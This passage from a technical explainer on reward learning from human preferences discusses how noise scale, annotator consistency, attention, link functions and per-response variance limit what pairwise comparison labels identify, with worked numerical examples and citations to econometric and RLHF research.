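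This is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it may seem. The page showed one response without the other, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap. Some of their explanations fitted their original choice. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, and a person could miss every swap and still pick the same response each time the two appeared side by side.

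If context shapes preferences, $\tau$ depends on what stays the same between the two occasions. When the wording and layout are identical both times, any effect they have on a particular annotator is counted as part of that person's stable leaning. A developer who rewords the instructions and reverses the order of the responses before asking again will measure a smaller $\tau$, but it is more likely to reflect differences between people that persist outside the annotation task.

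## The size of reward gaps and the noise in choices

Even when annotators' preferences are stable, the share who choose a response depends both on how much better it is and on how noisily people choose. Suppose the random part of utility has the same size for every response, and write that size, called the scale, as $s$:

$$U_i=r_i+s\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ follows the standard Gumbel distribution. Dividing both utilities by $s$ doesn't change which one is larger, so

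$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right).$$

A reward gap of 2 with a scale of 2 gives the same 73.1% share as a gap of 1 with a scale of 1. More generally, multiplying all the rewards and the scale by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Unlimited labels identify the ratio of the gap to the scale, $\Delta/s$, but if $s$ is unknown, the gap could be any positive number.

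Standard reward models set the scale to 1 instead of estimating it. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, explains that logit models fix the variance of each error at $\pi^2/6$, about 1.6, so the fitted coefficients measure effects relative to the noise. A gap of 1 between two reward scores is therefore 0.78 standard deviations of the noise in one response's utility. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, remark that setting the scale to 1 is just another way of saying that only the ratio of effects to noise is identified.

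Fixing the noise scale at 1 is harmless when the noise is the same everywhere, like measuring in feet instead of metres. When the noise varies, the unit of reward varies with it, and the scores don't show it. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1, and the annotators' noise scale is 1 in the morning and 2 at the end of a long shift. The share who prefer the better response falls from 73.1% to 62.2%, and a reward model trained only on the later labels estimates the gap as 0.5, although the true gap is still 1.

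### Caring more or choosing more consistently

Econometricians encountered this problem when comparing groups of people. Suppose volunteers and paid annotators both judge responses that differ in accuracy and brevity, and a logit model fitted to each group's judgments gives the coefficients in the table.

| Group | Coefficient on accuracy | Coefficient on brevity | Share preferring a response one unit more accurate | Share preferring a response one unit briefer |
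|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Paid annotators | 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% |

The paid annotators may care twice as much about both features. Or they may care exactly as much as the volunteers and choose with half the noise. To see why the labels can't decide, let $w_k$ be the weight that a group places on feature $k$, and let $\lambda=1/s$ be its consistency. (Econometricians often use the word "scale" for $\lambda$ instead of $s$.) The fitted coefficient is the product

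$$b_k=\lambda\, w_k ,$$

and the paid annotators' coefficients of 2 and 1 could come from weights of 2 and 1 with a consistency of 1, or from weights of 1 and 0.5 with a consistency of 2. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, describe these two accounts as observationally equivalent. They agree only on the trade-off, which is that one unit of accuracy is worth two units of brevity in both groups.

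Clearer instructions or more time per comparison should bring the volunteers' choices closer to those of the paid annotators if the volunteers are merely careless, but there is no reason to expect this if they care less about accuracy and brevity.

Sociologists have the same difficulty with outcomes that aren't choices. Allison's *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* examines promotions to associate professor among biochemists. The coefficient on published articles was 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women, which suggests that universities gave women less than half as much credit for each article. But women's careers may have depended more on factors missing from the data, which would shrink all of their coefficients. Once the model allowed for unequal residual variation, the difference in credit for articles was no longer statistically significant.

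In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two groups differ only in scale. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, set out the usual steps. The analyst first fits a separate model to each group. The analyst then fits a pooled model in which the groups have the same weights but may differ in consistency, and checks how much worse it fits. If $L_V$ and $L_P$ are the maximised log-likelihoods of the separate models and $L_{\text{pool}}$ that of the pooled one, the test statistic is

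$$2\,(L_V+L_P-L_{\text{pool}}).$$

With $K$ features, the separate models have $2K$ coefficients in total, and the pooled model has $K$ weights plus one ratio of consistencies. If the groups differ only in scale, the statistic therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples. Comparing this pooled model with one that also forces the consistencies to be equal tests whether the scale differs.

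If the paid annotators' coefficients had been 2 and 0.5, no single multiplier would turn the volunteers' coefficients into theirs, and with enough data the test would reject a pure scale difference. The actual coefficients of 2 and 1 pass, but they would also pass if the paid annotators chose with the same noise as the volunteers and cared twice as much. The test can therefore rule out a pure difference in scale but can't confirm one.

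It can also wrongly indicate that groups with nothing in common share preferences. Davis and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations, each with one sample of people who had ordinary preferences and another who chose completely at random. They report that an analyst could wrongly conclude that the two samples have similar preferences, because a random chooser has coefficients of zero, and zero times any set of weights is zero. A very low consistency therefore makes the random group compatible with the other group's weights, or with the opposite weights. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the estimated scale factor and the rescaled coefficients for every group, so that readers can see when a claim of shared preferences relies on a group whose choices reveal almost no preferences.

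### Why a better fit doesn't separate them

Comparing two groups ignores the differences between people within each group. A mixed logit, which is a logit model whose coefficients vary from person to person according to some distribution, allows for these, and researchers usually assume that the distribution is normal. Fiebig and colleagues thought that much of the variation might really be in consistency, with all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together. They proposed a generalized multinomial logit to capture both kinds of variation. If $w_k$ is the average weight on feature $k$, $v_{nk}$ is person $n$'s deviation from it, and $\lambda_n$ is the person's consistency, scaled to average 1, then the person's coefficient is

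$$b_{nk}=\lambda_n w_k+\gamma\, v_{nk}+(1-\gamma)\,\lambda_n v_{nk}.$$

When $\gamma=0$, consistency multiplies the person's whole weight, and when $\gamma=1$, it multiplies the average weight but not the person's deviation from it. If everyone is equally consistent, the formula reduces to an ordinary mixed logit. If nobody deviates from the average weights, people differ only in consistency.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten datasets of hypothetical choices, including medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza deliveries and holidays. By two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, the best model for every dataset was one with varying consistency. It was the generalized model for seven datasets and the consistency-only model for three. Variation in consistency accounted for more of the improvement in fit in the medical and mobile phone data than elsewhere, so they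 tentatively suggested that complicated options produce noisier choices.

Hess and Rose accept that people probably differ in consistency but deny that such models measure it. Choice probabilities depend only on the coefficients $b_{nk}$, so the generalized model is just one way of specifying how these coefficients vary across people. A better fit is evidence for its more flexible distribution, which can include both people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people who choose almost at random. Either varying consistency or varying weights could have produced that distribution.

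A numerical example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose each person has made enough choices to reveal the distribution of the coefficients on accuracy and brevity, and that the logarithms of the two coefficients are jointly normal, each with variance 0.5, with covariance 0.3. We have $\log b_{nk}=\log\lambda_n+\log w_{nk}$, where $w_{nk}$ is now the person's own weight. If consistency is independent of the weights and $\log\lambda_n$ has variance $v$, it adds $v$ to both variances and to the covariance, so the log weights have variances of $0.5-v$ and a covariance of $0.3-v$.

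With $v=0$, everybody is equally consistent, and people who care about accuracy tend to care about brevity too. The two tastes are unrelated with $v=0.3$ and perfectly opposed with $v=0.4$. A larger $v$ is impossible because the covariance would exceed the variances in absolute value, so the identified set for $v$ runs from 0 to 0.4. Even this upper limit disappears if consistency and weights may be related. But the variance of $\log(b_{n1}/b_{n2})$ is 0.4 in every case because consistency cancels from the ratio, so the data identify how much people differ in the trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

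Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, trace the confusion to how researchers use the generalized logit model. Most applications assume that a person's weights on different features are unrelated. A mixed logit for ten features can have 45 correlations between coefficients, while the usual generalized logit has a single parameter to represent them all. For instance, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap financing. The single parameter will absorb that correlation, and researchers will then report it as variation in scale.

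Separating differences in consistency from differences in tastes requires information beyond the choices. Hess and Rose exempt models that link consistency to measured characteristics of people or tasks, and models that use a separate measurement of consistency. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* takes the first approach, giving a method for including characteristics of the decision-maker in the generalized model. This approach still requires an assumption about tastes. For example, larger coefficients among experts on a product could mean that they choose more consistently or that they care more about every feature.

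### What common noise and shared rewards identify

Write $\ell=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ for the log-odds of a choice share. Under the logistic model, $\ell=\Delta/s$. If the noise is the same for two comparisons, it cancels when we divide one log-odds by the other:

$$\frac{\ell_{12}}{\ell_{23}}=\frac{\Delta_{12}}{\Delta_{23}}.$$

Common noise therefore identifies ratios of reward gaps. If two people or groups, $V$ and $P$, judge the same pair and share the same rewards, the gap cancels instead:

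$$\frac{\ell_P}{\ell_V}=\frac{s_V}{s_P}.$$

So if groups of annotators share the same rewards, their choices identify the ratio of their noise. In the example of the volunteers and paid annotators, this assumption implies that the volunteers' noise is twice as large. If a developer assumes neither common noise nor shared rewards, each share identifies only which response has the higher reward.

The assumption that all annotators are equally noisy matters even to a developer who has no interest in the noise. Suppose half of the annotators have a consistency of 1 and the other half 2, and the reward falls by 1 from A to B and by 1 again from B to C. Together, they choose A over B 80.6% of the time, B over C 80.6% of the time, and A over C 93.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1.42 for each of the first two pairs and 2.61 for A over C, so the reward gap between A and C appears to be 1.83 times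 the gap between A and B, instead of twice as large. No single Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled shares exactly, even though each annotator follows one.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use shared rewards to estimate the noise of different annotators. All annotators have the same reward function $r$, and an annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age or education, chooses with consistency $\lambda(x)$:

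$$P(1\succ 2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\lambda(x)\,[r_1-r_2]\big).$$

The reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response. The consistency has a similar form, $\lambda(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x)$, where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions and the model has to learn $\gamma$. $\lambda(x)$ can be negative, in which case the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

The fixed part $\psi_0$ makes $\gamma$ and the scale of the rewards identifiable. Without it, doubling every reward and halving $\gamma$ would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose $x$ is 1 for annotators with a relevant degree and 0 for the others, and $\lambda(x)=1+\gamma x$. Annotators without a degree then have a consistency of 1 by definition, so their log-odds equal the reward gaps. If their log-odds on a pair are 1 and those of the degree holders are 2, then $\gamma=1$. The data determine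 that degree holders are twice as consistent, although the analyst chose the unit. The learned part must also be unable to reproduce the fixed part. If $\psi$ contained a constant too, the model could raise or lower everyone's consistency together, and the unit would again be undetermined.

Liu and colleagues estimate the rewards and the consistencies in alternating steps and derive confidence intervals for the rewards. They then choose the candidate response whose interval has the highest lower limit, instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. The intervals shrink with more labels, but they don't account for the possibility that annotators have different rewards. If degree holders care twice as much about everything as other annotators do, their estimated consistency is twice as high. If degree holders value accuracy over brevity and other annotators do the reverse, no function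 $\lambda(x)$ can represent both groups, and the estimated reward is a compromise between them.

An annotator's characteristics may reveal little about how carefully that person works, so it would be better to estimate a separate consistency for each annotator. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for experts who compare the movements of simulated robots. Expert $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda_k[r_i-r_j])$. They call $\lambda_k$ the expert's trust, and prove what the choices identify under two conditions on experts with nonzero trust. First, their comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items. Second, the experts must be connected by overlaps, where two experts overlap if both have judged some pair with unequal rewards. Then any two solutions that fit the choices equally well satisfy

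$$r'=a\,r+b,\qquad \lambda'_k=\lambda_k/a,$$

for some number $b$ and some nonzero number $a$.

An example with two experts, Ana and Ben, illustrates the result. Suppose Ana's log-odds for A over B are 1, and Ben's for B over C are 2. The comparisons connect all three items, but Ana and Ben haven't judged the same pair, so the gap between B and C could be twice the gap between A and B, or Ben could be twice as consistent as Ana. Now suppose Ben also judges A against B, and his log-odds are 2. He is then twice as consistent as Ana, so the two gaps must be equal. The same reasoning applies to any number of experts if a chain of overlapping judgments links them.

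The theorem thus uses overlapping comparisons in place of the known function $\psi_0$ and needs no personal characteristics. But overlap is scarce in preference data, where many comparisons have a single annotator. The experiments by Hosseini and colleagues with simulated robots also give each expert a private set of pairs, a case that, as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't cover. A shared formula for the reward can sometimes replace overlap. If the reward is linear in known features and each annotator's comparisons vary in all of them, each annotator's labels identify $\lambda_k$ times the same list of weights, and comparing the lists gives the ratios of consistency. This identification depends on the formula being correct.

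The number $a$ in the theorem can be negative, so we can't tell from the labels whether most experts are reliable and one is perverse, meaning that they prefer the worse option, or most are perverse and one is reliable. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting training with all rewards equal and all experts equally trusted, so that the majority determines the direction of the rewards. In simulations with three reliable experts and one perverse one, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three perverse ones, it failed in all 200. When most experts were reliable but training started from large random rewards, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs.

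With human annotators, a minority that prefers short answers would look perverse on any pair where the majority preferred the longer answer. The algorithm would reverse or discount the minority's labels. That may be reasonable for a broken sensor, but the model can't distinguish a broken sensor from a person with different tastes.

### Differences that annotators don't notice

So far each person's noise has been the same for every comparison. That is unlikely when annotators read text. Most people notice at once that an answer is gibberish, but they may miss a wrong date in a fluent essay even if the date matters a great deal. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a consistency that depends on the pair:

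$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\lambda_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j),\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

Here $r$ is the reward that a person would assign after considering all the relevant information. The multiplier $\lambda_{ij}$ represents attention, and the default $\eta_{ij}$ is a tendency to choose one response for reasons other than its reward, such as its position or formatting. The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting information. When information takes more effort to get, $\lambda_{ij}$ is smaller.

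An even split then has two explanations. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that annotators don't notice. Xing proves that labels can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Take any rewards and any attention multipliers at all, and set the default to

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\lambda_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j).$$

The model now fits every share exactly. A response chosen 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, could be *worse* than the alternative by 1 if attention is 1 and the default in its favour is 2. If we rule out defaults, the majority on each pair prefers the better response, but the size of the gap remains unknown because any positive gap $r_i-r_j$ fits the share if attention is $\ell_{ij}/(r_i-r_j)$.

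A standard reward model can rank responses wrongly even when the better response in every pair is known. Xing gives an example, and the table shows a version of it with moderate log-odds.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

A is the best response and wins both of its comparisons. But if the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit with C's reward fixed at zero gives A a reward of 0.98 and B 1.11. B's easy win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. More labels would make these estimates more precise but would not correct their order.

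Low attention also means that a developer needs more honest comparisons to learn the sign of a reward gap. Suppose the true gap is either 1 or −1, there are no defaults, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of choosing the wrong sign. Under Xing's lower bound, the developer needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1. Someone who knows only the share of votes can't tell which case applies, because the labels depend on the product of gap and attention.

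Some evidence suggests that real comparisons don't fit a single score. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena between 32 language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling error. Violations of this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling error alone ($p=0.008$). This is weak evidence about attention because the votes combine different people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern, as in the example of annotators with unequal consistency. The excess was also small, and it became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model.

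Stronger evidence comes from a task in which the experimenter controlled the true gap. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Because the gaps were known, each person's consistency could be measured directly from their choices, and it ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. People who differ sixfold on such a simple question seem unlikely to be equally consistent when comparing essays, though judging angles isn't the same as having a preference.

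Xing suggests three responses: helping annotators pay more attention, measuring how they reach their decisions (for instance by recording response times), and reporting bounds on the reward instead of a single estimate. Helping annotators works because it changes $\lambda_{ij}$ without changing the rewards. A developer could give a random half of the annotators a list of factual errors in each response. If 52% of annotators without the list prefer one response and 80% of those with the list do, the difference was probably hard to notice without help. If the figure is 52% in both groups, the responses may be equally good, or the list may omit what distinguishes them.

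Bounding the reward gap requires a limit on how inattentive people can be. With a 52% share, the log-odds are 0.08. If there are no defaults and attention lies between 0.1 and 1, the reward gap lies between 0.08 and 0.8. If there may also be a default of up to 0.1 in either direction, the gap could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, so the developer no longer knows which response is better. Reporting a single number would hide this uncertainty.

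### When the link function is unknown

All of these calculations turn shares into log-odds, which assumes that the link function is logistic. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that a different link can reverse a decision even if the choice probabilities are known exactly. In the paper's example, people prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%.

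The logistic link fits these shares with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. So does a link made of straight lines. For a gap $d$ of up to 0.3, it gives a choice probability of $0.5+d$. For larger gaps, up to the point where the probability reaches 1, it gives

$$0.8+0.516\,(d-0.3),$$

and negative gaps follow by symmetry. Under this link, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 produce the same three shares. The logistic fit makes the lower gap 1.64 times the upper one, and the straight-line fit makes it 1.5 times as large.

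Now suppose an agent can have the middle outcome for certain or take a gamble that leads to the best outcome with probability 0.61 and to the worst with probability 0.39. The gamble's expected reward is

$$0.61\times 0.847-0.39\times 1.386=-0.024$$

under the logistic fit, and

$$0.61\times 0.2-0.39\times 0.3=0.005$$

under the other. The logistic fit favours the certain outcome, worth 0, and the straight-line fit favours the gamble. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which makes both fits favour the certain outcome.)

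The two fits disagree only if the probability of the best outcome is between 0.600 and 0.621, but other possible links can disagree over a much wider range. Let $d_1$ be the gap between the best and middle outcomes and $d_2$ the gap between the middle and worst. If we assume only that the link is symmetric and increases with the gap, the three shares imply that $0<d_1<d_2$ and nothing more. The gamble is worth taking when the probability of the best outcome exceeds $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$, which could be any number between 0.5 and 1, so even a 90% chance of the best outcome might not justify the risk of the worst.

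The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang have made a similar argument about happiness surveys, in which people call themselves, for example, "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The answers rank people but don't determine how far apart the categories are. If everyone in one town is pretty happy, and another town is split evenly between very happy and not too happy, the towns have equal average happiness under scores of 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 make the divided town happier on average, and scores of 3, 2.5 and 1 make it less happy. The divided town is like the gamble, with proportions of people in place of probabilities.

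Comparisons have an advantage over such surveys because reward gaps must add up. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. If the noise has the same distribution in every comparison, the two gaps are equal under any link, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. The share preferring A to C therefore shows what the link predicts for a doubled gap, which is 94.1% for a logistic link and 95.4% for a probit link. Even if both 80% shares were known exactly, it would take about 1,400 labels on A and C for these predictions to differ by two standard errors, but the link can still be identified with enough data. With enough responses at closely spaced levels of reward, a developer could recover the whole link, except for the unit of reward.

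*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies this idea to training language models. The method assumes that the same increasing link applies to every comparison, but it doesn't assume a particular shape. For each candidate policy, one version works out the rewards for which that policy would be optimal, then finds the increasing link that best fits the labels given those rewards. It keeps the policy with the best overall fit. Kallus proves that under suitable conditions this converges to the best policy as the data grow. The main condition is that the comparisons are varied enough for the adding-up argument to work across the whole range of reward gaps, which requires far more than the three outcomes in the example by Wang and colleagues.

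What the method recovers about rewards is limited to

$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+c(x),\qquad a>0 .$$

The function $c(x)$ is the free constant for each prompt, and $a$ is the unknown unit. Kallus makes the unit irrelevant by changing how the developer limits the policy. The usual method fixes $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The unit then matters, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Kallus instead fixes a limit on the average drift over prompts. If the rewards double, the penalty strength needed to stay within that limit also doubles, and the policy stays the same.

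A fixed budget can handle an unknown reward unit if all prompts share it. But if annotators are less consistent on some prompts than on others, the unit varies by prompt, and no single link applies to all comparisons. Suppose the better of two responses has a true advantage of 1 on both a cooking question and a medical question, but annotators are half as consistent on the medical one. The labels then imply gaps of 1 and 0.5. If the starting model produces the two responses equally often and the budget leads to a penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the trained model gives the better response 88% of the time on the cooking question but only 73% on the medical question, solely because annotators found the medical answers harder to judge.

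## A mean and a variance for every response

Noise can also vary between responses. People may broadly agree about a plain summary of an article and disagree widely about the same summary in verse, even if the two are equally good on average. A single score can't represent this, so some researchers train reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response.

These Gaussian reward models assume that the utility of response $i$, as it varies between people and occasions, follows a normal distribution with mean $r_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. If the utilities of two responses are independent, their difference is normal too, with mean $r_1-r_2$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$. Response 1 wins when the difference is positive, so

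$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

This probit model, in which each response has its own noise variance, is known as Case III of Thurstone's theory of comparison. The simpler Case V gives every item the same variance, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) uses it to measure perceived quality.

### Hidden context and jailbreaks

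*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the idea to language models. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't observe, such as the annotator's identity. It proposes two kinds of reward model. The mean-and-variance model is the Gaussian one above. The categorical model gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. Its predicted probability that one response beats another is the chance that a utility drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second, with ties counted as half a win.

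They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which instruction the annotators had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then applied the trained reward models to 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Each pair contained a safe response and one that gave the harmful help.

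| Reward model | Ranks responses by | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For a Gaussian, the 1st percentile is $r-2.33\,s$, so ranking by it penalises responses with a large spread. Jailbroken responses tend to have a large spread because they look good to someone judging helpfulness and bad to someone judging harm. With this ranking, the mean-and-variance model preferred the jailbroken response 38 times, a modest improvement on the ordinary model's 47, and the categorical model preferred it 25 times. When responses were ranked by their means instead, both new models did worse than the ordinary one.

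Siththaranjan and colleagues left open when such a model recovers the true distribution of utilities.

### One share for four unknowns

A pair of responses has two means and two standard deviations, but the pair's labels provide only one number, the share of comparisons that response 1 wins. Every row of the next table implies a share of 76%.

| Response 1: mean, standard deviation | Response 2: mean, standard deviation | 1st percentile of response 1 | 1st percentile of response 2 |
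|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1.33 | −2.33 |
| 2, 2 | 0, 2 | −2.65 | −4.65 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0, 1.4 | 0.53 | −3.26 |
| 1, 1.4 | 0, 0.2 | −2.26 | −0.47 |

In the last row, response 2 has the higher 1st percentile. The labels on one pair do not determine which response has the higher 1st percentile unless one response wins more than 99% of the time. If the unit of reward is chosen so that $s_1^2+s_2^2=1$, a win rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 2.33 between the means. When the gap is smaller and nearly all the noise belongs to response 1, the response with the higher mean, subtracting $2.33\,s_1$ from its mean puts its 1st percentile below that of response 2.

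HH-RLHF usually has one pair of responses per prompt, so the jailbreak results can't have come from treating each pair separately. A neural network gives similar responses similar means and variances, which in effect pools thousands of comparisons. This pooling relies on an assumption about which responses resemble each other, which may be a good one for refusals and dangerous instructions.

The first two rows of the table illustrate a problem that more comparisons can't solve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the zero and the unit of reward are as arbitrary here as in simpler models. Both can differ by prompt, so these means and standard deviations imply the same choices as the original ones:

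$$r'(x,y)=a(x)\,r(x,y)+c(x),\qquad s'(x,y)=a(x)\,s(x,y),\qquad a(x)>0 .$$

This change preserves the ranking of responses to one prompt by their 1st percentile, because it multiplies every percentile by $a(x)$ and shifts it by $c(x)$. It can change the ranking by the pessimistic score of Hahami and colleagues, which subtracts $s^2/(2\beta)$ from the mean. With $\beta=0.1$, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4 scores 1.2, and one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2 scores 1.3. Halving all four numbers changes no choice probability, but the scores become 0.8 and 0.7, which reverses the ranking.

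The free constants $c(x)$ also affect measures that compare different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with an $r^2$, the variance of the mean utilities divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. It was 0.53 for the mixed data and at least 0.77 for data labelled by a single criterion, which fits their explanation. But the variance of the means includes differences between prompts, which $c(x)$ can make arbitrarily large. The gap between these $r^2$ values therefore depends partly on the level the network happened to set for each prompt.

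Later models fix the unit differently. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which trains a Gaussian reward model on users' choices among suggested questions, adds a term to the training loss that pulls the standard deviations towards 1. Zhang and colleagues set the unit through cut-points. They use labels that distinguish slight from significant preferences, and assign ties to utility differences of less than 0.5 and significant preferences to differences of at least 1.5. In their tests, the original mean-and-variance model was poor at finding the pairs that divided annotators. It ranked a divided pair above another pair 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Their version reached 62% and 58%.

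In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put Gaussian rewards inside a logistic choice rule. They note that a variance matters little except relative to the gaps between means, so they measure a response's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses. When they tested the measure by reversing a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell. This test is limited evidence about variance, since contradictory labels also push the means together, which would increase the overlap even if every variance stayed the same.

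### Comparing many responses to the same prompt

The means and variances are more likely to be identifiable if people compare many responses to the same prompt. With $n$ responses, there are $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations. The zero and unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, which leaves $2n-2$ unknowns, while the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, grows faster.

| Responses | Unknowns, $2n-2$ | Shares, $n(n-1)/2$ |
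|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Counting doesn't prove that there is only one solution, but it is possible to see where the information comes from. Let $z_{ij}=\Phi^{-1}(P(i\succ j))$. Rearranging the choice probability gives

$$s_i^2+s_j^2=\frac{(r_i-r_j)^2}{z_{ij}^2}.$$

We write $V_{ij}$ for the right-hand side. With four responses, $V_{12}+V_{34}$, $V_{13}+V_{24}$ and $V_{14}+V_{23}$ must all equal the sum of the four variances. This gives two equations in two unknown means, once we fix the zero and the unit of the reward scale. The equations are quadratic, so they may have more than one solution. A fifth response adds equations that can rule out the wrong solutions.

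The argument depends on the errors being independent. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, explains that comparisons can't determine an unrestricted covariance matrix in a Thurstone model, only a class of matrices. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that many covariance matrices imply the same variances for the differences between scores, and treats only those variances as identifiable. When the data consist only of preference shares, identifying even those variances requires a further restriction, because for any means that rank the responses as the majorities do, each pair's variance can be chosen to match its share.

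Independence is a strong enough restriction to reveal an unusually noisy response. Suppose five responses have means of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and standard deviations of 1, except for the middle response, whose standard deviation is 3. The middle response beats the worst and loses to the best 74% of the time each. With equal noise, both figures would be 92%. Changing the middle response's mean instead would bring one figure closer to 74% but push the other further away, so only extra noise explains both.

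Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test of this kind. The options were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was $a$, and from 0.8 upwards it was either $2a$ or 0, with equal probability. Their models correctly gave a high variance to the options above 0.8.

But if the noise changes gradually with quality, the shares carry almost no information about the noise. The table gives two accounts of the same five responses.

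| Response | Account 1: mean | Account 1: standard deviation | Account 2: mean | Account 2: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.69 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2.78 | 1.88 |

In the second account, the best response is over three times as noisy as the worst. Yet each of the ten shares differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between the accounts, because the larger gaps at the top of the scale almost exactly offset the extra noise there. Telling the accounts apart would take hundreds of thousands of labels on every pair. The variances may be identified in theory, but a developer who fits this model to real comparisons could arrive at either account.

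When the means are equal, every share is 50% whatever the standard deviations, so the shares provide no information about the variances. But a developer choosing between two responses of equal average quality, one bland and the other divisive, would especially want to know the variances.

Recovering variances also requires assuming that utilities are normal. Applying any increasing function to every utility leaves each person's preference in every comparison unchanged. The exponential function, for example, turns normal utilities with means 0 and 2 and equal standard deviations of 1 into skewed ones with standard deviations of 2.2 and 16. No comparison could show which description is right. The categorical model has the same limitation because its predictions depend only on the order of the ten utility levels. Their even spacing is therefore a convention, as are the variances calculated from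 it.

### Judging a response against two fixed standards

Labels of another kind can settle the matter. Suppose annotators look at one response at a time and say whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Each question compares the response with an anchor, a fixed reference level. If the two levels are $\tau_1<\tau_2$, the share of annotators who place the response above level $k$ is

$$q_k=P(U\ge\tau_k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

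Write $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, so that $r-\tau_k=s\,z_k$ for both levels. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates $r$, and Fang and colleagues obtain

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1 .$$

For example, if the levels are 0 and 1, and 84% of annotators call a response acceptable and 31% call it excellent, then $z_1=0.994$ and $z_2=-0.496$, so $s=1/1.490=0.67$ and $r=0+0.67\times 0.994=0.67$. A single level $\tau$ would give only the ratio of $r-\tau$ to $s$.

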